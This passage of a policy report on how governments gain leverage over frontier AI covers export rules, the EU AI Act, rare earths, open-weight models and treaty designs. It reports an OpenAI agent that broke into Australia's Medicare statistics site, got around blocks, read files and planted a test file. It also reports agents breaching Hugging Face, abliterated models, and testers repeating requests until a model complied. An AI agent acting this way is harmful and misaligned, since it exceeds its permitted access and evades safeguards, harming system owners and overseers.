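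The Commission could add American export rules on AI to the annex. This wouldn't help if a model were withdrawn, since Anthropic's European subsidiaries can't supply Claude if the parent cuts them off. It would affect a European data centre that has to choose between dropping a Chinese customer and losing its supply of Nvidia chips. Moonshot, which has reportedly been looking for computing power in Europe, would benefit. But European governments seem unlikely to want Moonshot as a customer badly enough to put their own operators in that position.

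Host governments can also block information. After Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in 1965, the United Nations imposed an oil embargo, but subsidiaries of Shell, BP, Mobil and others kept the country supplied through South Africa, and its fuel consumption almost doubled. When Mobil's American parent tried to find out what its South African affiliates had known, it was obstructed by a South African law that made sending such information abroad a crime, according to the Institut de Droit International report. China's Data Security Law of 2021 similarly forbids companies to give foreign law enforcement data stored in China without official approval. Host governments could use such laws to obstruct limits on AI that depend on a parent company reporting what its foreign laboratory does.

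### The EU's answer to coercion

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU put pressure on a foreign government, whereas blocking laws put it on Europe's own companies. It applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether this is coercion, and the EU must then try to negotiate. If that fails, it can respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on exports. No single member state can veto the response, whereas one could when the EU wanted to use SWIFT against another country.

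The order against Anthropic would probably not qualify as coercion, because Washington asked nothing of any European government. But the instrument does cover the kind of leverage that global AI control would need. If an American president told Europe to admit inspectors to its data centres or lose access to Claude, he would be threatening to restrict trade to change European policy, and the EU could respond by shutting American cloud companies out of public contracts. The rules also tell the EU to consider whether the other country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. A demand for safety inspections would therefore be harder to call coercion if other governments supported it than if it came from Washington alone.

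American threats so far have had aims other than AI safety. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and technology laws he considered unfair to American companies. He was using access to chips to press for less regulation, whereas the safety argument depends on using it to press for more. In January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, French president Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Trump dropped the threat before the EU acted.

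### Rules for the European market

A host government can also set conditions for selling to its citizens. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, though open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would exceed the EU threshold, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

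These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a company to take the model off the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, far more than under California's law. The AI Act also applies to Moonshot and Mistral if they sell in the EU.

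Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. Companies must meet the EU's standard to sell there, and if running two versions of a product costs more than it saves, they use the stricter version everywhere. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, many firms rebuilt their systems for storing personal data and saw no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries.

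Schwab and colleagues review the argument that AI is different because companies can split compliance by market, using the same trained model everywhere and changing only the documentation. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model and $2 million on the documents the EU wants. It can give those documents to European customers and much thinner ones to everyone else without training another model. The opposing argument is based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the leading American developers have signed. The code's safety measures apply to the model and not to a particular service, and a second model for other markets would cost another $500 million.

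Each argument seems right about some duties. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once, before release, so a test done for European regulators also benefits users in Brazil. Americans can read a published summary of training data as easily as Europeans can. But a developer can switch filters on or off by country and give confidential risk reports only to European officials. It can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled images, citing unpredictable regulation. Bargaining power between Europe and America then depends on how much the developer needs European customers and how much Europeans need the model.

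The researcher Anton Leicht doubts that this kind of rule-making can still work. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile because Washington now notices such laws. The first large fine against an American developer will be a better test of the Act than its text, and might also bring the kind of retaliation that Trump threatened in 2025.

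### European and Canadian replies to the June order

The European Commission responded cautiously at first to the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were studying the practical effects. He also said the episode illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Canadian leaders were alarmed too, and that allied capitals worried arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. Neither these governments nor Britain, whose request for an exemption had failed, is known to have threatened anything in return.

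The European Commission had published its plan for a Cloud and AI Development Act earlier in June, before the order. The act would support AI research, expand data centres in the EU, and steer public buyers (and perhaps some private ones) towards European cloud companies. According to the Solicitors Journal (2026), the money would come from existing EU programmes, member states and private investors. The journal's contributors doubted that Europe could create a thriving industry so late through laws and subsidies. The act would also help cloud services more than models, and a French cloud company that uses Nvidia chips still depends on American supply.

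European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, since the Americans can switch theirs off "at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons". Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing, modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries built up together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts. It could tie these contracts to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats.

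Building a domestic model removes the source of the threat. In the earlier formula, it reduces both the monthly loss and the time to a replacement, and no foreign official can reverse that by sending a letter. But building one is slow and expensive. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers because he thought nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind, that Europe lacked both large data centres and the electricity for them, and that German power generation was back at its 1985 level.

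Standard AI contracts don't make a cut-off less likely. The Solicitors Journal warns that many suppliers may suspend service whenever the law requires it, and that their terms often treat a government order as an event beyond anyone's control, so the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can negotiate for notice, lower fees or a right to leave, but no clause can make Anthropic break American law. Röttger's proposal therefore depends mostly on its trade threats and on promises Washington itself would make.

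A copy of the model weights in a data centre under European control would protect European governments better than any clause in an agreement, because they could still use it after a cut-off. Anthropic would probably not agree to this without Washington's approval, and giving approval would weaken Washington's hold. Washington might still approve if it wanted allies to accept limits on AI, because the copy would make its offer of access believable. But it would also be sharing control of a dangerous technology with another state, and would want to know who had access to the weights.

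The Solicitors Journal article suggests waiting as a third option. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but gave up after the software became freely available everywhere. The comparison has limits, as the article says. Anyone could copy encryption software onto a home computer, but nobody can do that with a hosted frontier model, so waiting works only if open-weight models keep catching up.

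### Rare earths and the ownership rule

China has bargained back more successfully than Europe because it had something to withhold. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the licence requirements of the American trade blacklists to foreign firms in which listed parties together hold at least half. According to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), stakes of 30 and 20 percent are enough, but control through board seats is not. American officials had this rule in mind when they warned the Dutch about Nexperia.

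Ten days later China widened its April export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets for motors and precision machines, including those that make chips. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. Like the United States, it now claimed authority over some goods made in other countries. The October rules covered foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China also put exports for advanced chips under case-by-case review. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

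Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October controls but kept its April ones, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027 while they negotiated a longer deal. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the Chinese extension. BIS has not repealed the Affiliates Rule and can bring it back without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

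The earlier formula for when a threat works left out retaliation. If a target that refuses a demand can hurt the home government in return, that government is less likely to carry out its threat, and everyone can see this in advance. China's threat to withhold rare earths had this effect in 2025, and Beijing did not have to promise anything about AI in return.

China's hold on rare earths seems to limit how far the United States goes, without stopping it altogether or reversing the chip controls. The rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect ten days after the two sides extended their truce, and it applies its own ownership test to Chinese companies. China's hold may also weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, which Japan began to support after China cut off its supply in 2010.

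### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has no frontier developer and much less to withhold than China or the EU. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had already failed to get private data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

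The Australian government did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing past training and tests, and on 10 September emailed a public address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email was sent. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman in California about a week before the email.

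The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. He said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In a speech to the United Nations that day, he argued for international safeguards. Three days earlier, Australia had joined Norway and Finland in calling for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

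An Australian parliamentary inquiry wanted to question Altman, but he declined to appear and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Australia had no way to make OpenAI open its records in California. Everything it learned about why and how the agent acted came from the company or from traces on the Australian server.

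The government could not punish OpenAI either. The agent had broken no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced

- a regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties;
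- compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, within a fixed time;
- work on a new criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law.

The rules would also require evaluation of open-weight models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to put the legislation to parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Their support makes the law easier to pass, but it doesn't show how much Australia could compel a company that objected. Australia has refused the two companies once, denying them an exemption from copyright law for training and telling them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders.

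Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the bodies that evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on their findings. Australia could fine OpenAI's local business, exclude the company from government contracts or ban the sale of its products. The threat of a ban is not very believable, because Australians would lose ChatGPT and the government wants American AI companies to invest in the country.

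Market rules can also miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had never released the agent that broke into the portal, so no test before sale in Australia would have caught it. The EU has much the same problem, since the AI Act's duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. An offence of failing to prevent harm would cover internal models, because the damage would be in Australia. But if the executives responsible stayed in California, Australia would have to ask the United States to extradite them, and extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries.

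## Developers and open models outside the home government's reach

American law can't bind Moonshot, Z.ai or someone who has already downloaded their models. How much that matters depends largely on how far those two companies and other rivals are behind American developers.

### How far behind the rivals are

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The leading Chinese models and the leading open-weight models are now largely the same. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discuss all come from China, whereas they used to be almost always versions of Meta's Llama.

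Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in only 5 percent of repeated statistical samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

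The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is worth

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The same index therefore supports an answer of four, six or seven months, depending on the definition.

The gap between open models and the frontier also differs by task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released almost seven months before it. AISI also reports gaps of six to ten months for models from 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October 2026, of six to seven months on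 cyber tasks for GLM-5.3. On a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months.

Public tests tend to make open models look stronger than they are, possibly because developers train harder for those tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two programming tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on a public test, but 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test that CAISI wrote. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because that test is harder and leaves more room for models to differ. In May, when CAISI included two tests that developers couldn't have trained on, it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost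 a factor of two.

A model can also be close to the best models on average but far behind them on the hardest tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code they chose, on about half the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

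All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as today's rivals. A government that wants to contain a new danger needs to know how long rivals will take to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. The post also projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to eleven months after its launch.

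Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones disagree. HeadTopics reported in December that, according to the engineer Sebastian Raschka, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after an equally good American model came out. Raschka uses an old version of the Artificial Analysis index so that scores stay comparable over time. Artificial Analysis has since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and on its current index Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and distillation. Six or seven months seems a fair central estimate for late 2026, with a longer gap on the most dangerous tasks.

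### How long a lead would last if only America stopped

Suppose Washington ordered American developers to stop training more capable models, and no other country did the same. Its lead would last for

months = 12 × lead ÷ (rivals' pace − American pace)

with the lead in points on Epoch AI's index and each pace in points a year. The table assumes a lead of 8 points. It also assumes that both sides were gaining 14 points a year before the halt, since Chinese models have roughly kept their distance. Nobody knows how much rivals would slow down without distillation and rented chips. Half speed is a plausible bad case for them, because a source familiar with Moonshot expects the time between its big releases to double or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

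| Case | American pace | Rivals' pace | Lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stops, rivals keep their pace | 0 | 14 | 7 months |
| US stops, rivals lose a quarter of their pace | 0 | 10.5 | 9 months |
| US stops, rivals lose half their pace | 0 | 7 | 14 months |
| US halves its pace, rivals keep theirs | 7 | 14 | 14 months |
| Both halve their pace | 7 | 7 | Indefinitely |

Epoch AI gives a range of 7 to 11 points for the lead, so the first case could mean 6 to 9 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The larger gap resembles the third case, but it assumes that China had never been able to follow closely. Developers cut off now would keep what they had already learned.

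The table probably overstates how fast rivals would pull ahead after catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying ideas and training on a stronger model's answers mainly help a developer catch up. To overtake, the developer has to find new methods faster than companies that often have ten times its computing power. The United States would also keep its chips during a halt and could resume development. But China might spend more in response, or its developers might use AI to speed up their own research, and either would shorten the lead.

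American companies also have models that outsiders can't use, and the index doesn't include them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch.

A slowdown would set American developers back much less than a halt, and ChinaTalk argues that it is more compatible with keeping their lead than many people think. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from its answers, so the gap might hardly change. And because each further gain takes several times more computing power, American developers could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than expected.

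### Why published weights escape control

Nobody can recall published weights, and running them requires no help from the developer. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and put them on its own servers.

Some users modify models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, a process called abliteration, and share them on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, add filters or ban users, as AISI points out. The remaining safeguards can be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the requests until it complied.

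Large models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes of memory and require 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few people have that at home, but a company or a criminal group could rent it. Smaller models need much less, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models able to run on consumer hardware matched the most capable models from a year or less earlier.

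American export rules don't cover published software or technology. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, something counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule followed this principle and would have controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted open ones. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since requiring a licence for them would achieve little when people could download a better one. The exclusion means that a Canadian who needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question in June 2026 could have downloaded its weights without one if Anthropic had already posted them online.

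The US government could require an American company to get a licence before publishing a model, but it couldn't require the same of a developer in Beijing. The White House's testing framework doesn't help, because it has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The US government has some power over the companies that distribute and run open models. Hugging Face is American, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it. The Commerce Department can ban transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, so it could try to make Hugging Face remove a Chinese model. People could still get the files from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or from each other, so removal would deter casual users more than determined ones.

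Washington can exert more control through cloud companies, because many customers pay Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm to run a model instead of downloading it. Those firms could check who their customers are, keep records and refuse suspicious requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. However, most of them work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Retraining a model removes its built-in restrictions, though a cloud company's own checks may remain in place.

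### Who uses Chinese open models, and why

Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Developers had built more than 151,000 other models on Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models had about 1 percent of traffic in late 2024, and by April 2026 Chinese developers had more than 45 percent. The OpenRouter shares exaggerate China's position in the whole market because, as Epoch AI notes, most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter.

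Price is the main attraction. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions to the use of their models. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones.

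Some customers want a model that runs on their own servers, so that no data goes to the developer. Others want one that nobody else can change or switch off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked requests from Hugging Face staff who were trying to analyse the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own servers.

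There are good reasons to be cautious about using DeepSeek's models. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. The institute also worries about hidden instructions that users couldn't detect, though it says there is no public evidence that Beijing has planted any. A foreign ministry might reasonably refuse to use such a model for its correspondence, but a shop that uses it to write product descriptions faces little risk.

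The American government loses leverage over any customer who can run a good enough model independently. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable models regularly in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Like Knight's similar proposal, this would give the United States more influence but less leverage.

Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. The six leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If others did the same, the models already published would remain available but become more outdated over time.

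### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. Companies could generally export ordinary commercial software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for a computer to try them all, and about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys of 128 bits, the length Americans could get in domestic versions. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit export version in eight days, using spare computers at the institutions where he worked.

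Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. PGP's supporters also published its source code as a book, which could be exported legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

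Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the encryption export controls in court after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. According to Solicitors Journal, the controls were by then hurting American companies without doing much for national security.

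The export controls continued to weaken software security after they had stopped serving their purpose. Many web servers still accepted the weakened export keys after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The comparison works well for published weights, since GLM-5.2 has spread much as PGP did, and an order to take it down would probably do about as little to stop it as the investigation of Zimmermann did to stop PGP. It works badly for developing frontier models, because anyone who understood the published mathematics could write a strong encryption program at home, whereas training a rival to Fable 5 takes thousands of chips. Chip controls, which had no equivalent in the 1990s, can slow down a developer before there is a model to copy.

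Encryption with a 128-bit key was good enough for nearly every user, so once it had spread, there was nothing left to withhold. A published AI model, by contrast, falls behind within months, so a government that lost control of this year's models could still control access to next year's if they were clearly better and were hosted rather than published.

The Bernstein case is a weaker guide for AI model weights than for source code. It helped Bernstein's argument that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. Nobody can read trillions of model weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than an essay. But it might also find that an American company that publishes weights is taking part in public scientific debate. No court has decided this question, and a ban on publishing weights would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit.

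### Whether controlling the leaders is enough

The best reply to these objections is that new dangers appear first in the most advanced models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and both came from companies under American authority. If the US government tests the leading companies' models and limits their release, it learns of a danger before other developers can reproduce it. AISI sees this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

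That preparation time has held up fairly well so far. In May, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on several well-known tests, which Axios took as a sign that the lead could shrink quickly. But Kimi K3 was still far behind on the hardest attacks in the joint British and American tests. In the autumn, more than six months after the launch of Mythos Preview, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match it.

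Whether six months is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they have early access to the model that finds them. Even then, the fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A power company can't replace its control equipment in six months, and a government probably couldn't develop and stockpile a vaccine that quickly.

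Controlling the leading companies also does little to prevent accidents at other companies. If a Chinese developer lost control of an agent during training, American rules wouldn't have applied to it, and the six-month gap would help only if Americans had run into the same problem first and told others how to avoid it.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because if they slowed further, unrestricted Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. She argues that without a figure, officials can always say the country must get further ahead before slowing down.

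As a rough guide, the current framework's 30-day review before release takes up less than a fifth of a six-month lead. The 90-day review that the White House dropped in May would take up about half. These delays don't add up from one model to the next, provided companies keep training during the review. But on the table's assumptions, rivals would reach a permanent cap on the capability of American models within about 7 to 14 months. After that, the cap would restrain only American companies unless other governments had adopted it too.

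## Turning leverage into international rules

A government that wanted lasting limits on AI would need other governments to adopt them too. Washington can bargain with its power to withhold chips or hosted models. A bargain also needs a stated condition for access, an assurance that governments that comply will benefit, limits that the leading country accepts for itself, and a way to verify compliance.

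### What a threat leaves out

Neither the June order nor the November chip rule set conditions that other governments could meet to regain access. Pressure like this can slow a country's companies, but it produces no limits because the country's government has no terms to accept.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if he thinks he will be safe standing still. Iran had reason to doubt that compliance would protect it from American sanctions. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits, but Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. A treaty that the Senate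 had approved would be harder to abandon than a president's promise, though presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties too.

If the leading country asks others to limit AI development but refuses limits for itself, it is asking its rivals to stay behind. China would have little reason to cap its training runs while American companies carried on, unless it expected to fall behind anyway. Allies without frontier developers would object less, but their parliaments would still ask why data centres in Oslo need inspectors if those in Texas do not.

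Without inspections, a country can break an agreement unnoticed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections because they feared losing trade secrets, as Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. AI developers would probably have the same fear. Inspections also help countries that comply. Without them, Iran could not have shown that it was keeping its side of the nuclear deal.

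Aviation has an arrangement with all four parts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet them. If a regulator falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States. In January 2014 it downgraded India's safety rating, which stopped Indian airlines from adding American routes. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015. American airlines have to meet the same standards. But India gave up nothing it valued by complying, whereas a country that accepted a cap on AI might lose its chance to lead.

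### Three designs

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build a club around their hold on the chip supply chain, to which they contribute more than 90 percent of the value. Members would make three commitments:

- Regulate frontier AI at home, by testing models for dangerous abilities before release and monitoring the largest computing providers. Models without such abilities would fall outside the scheme.
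- Share the benefits, especially with poorer members, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- Keep dangerous AI from non-members, with export controls on chips, cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

A central organisation would host negotiations over standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and powerful states would use their intelligence services to find lapses. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

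Sharing makes the plan more than a cartel, but it is also a weak point, because a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Hosted access avoids most of that problem, but after June 2026 poorer countries might not value it highly. O'Keefe also worries that members would go easy on their own national champions, or start building frontier AI inside government, where regulators have less power. He thinks the plan would be seriously weaker if China made its own chips and stayed outside.

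JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's comment on the proposal, suggests inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because they might otherwise form a rival coalition. China has already formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). A country choosing between American-led and Chinese-led groups could demand better terms from each, so Washington might have to offer more and ask for less.

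Belfield proposes four institutions, starting with domestic regulation. Governments would require developers to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, protect the weights, report on data centres and pass tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards, monitor projects and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if the agency had found their rules compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly with private companies, starting with a pilot project and later absorbing the remaining projects.

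The chip agreement would need only a handful of countries at first, such as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects it to stay effective because chips go out of date quickly, so a country that stockpiled them would soon need more. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again. This would give China a way out of the present controls, although Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin without China, given the antagonism between China and the United States and American fears of espionage.

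Some of the assumptions behind this plan are weaker than they were two years ago. In 2024 Belfield judged that independence from the allied supply chain was years if not decades away, but Meituan has since trained a model without American chips. He also thought no start-up could afford frontier training, but Moonshot, a start-up, has come close to the frontier. Distillation probably helped, and limits on the largest training runs would not cover it.

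*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI standards through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, for having adequate rules and the capacity to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a developer's secrets. The organisation would not cover military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

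International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a violator is a burden each member would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement part of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to organise to stop them. But if one of a few key markets left, others might leave too, or fall back on a weaker version without compulsory enforcement.

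The import ban would also be hard to enforce. If a shirt factory in Vietnam uses a Chinese model to plan its shifts, a customs officer in Rotterdam can't tell from the shirts. Governments could limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, but then the ban would hurt uncertified countries less.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Certified jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
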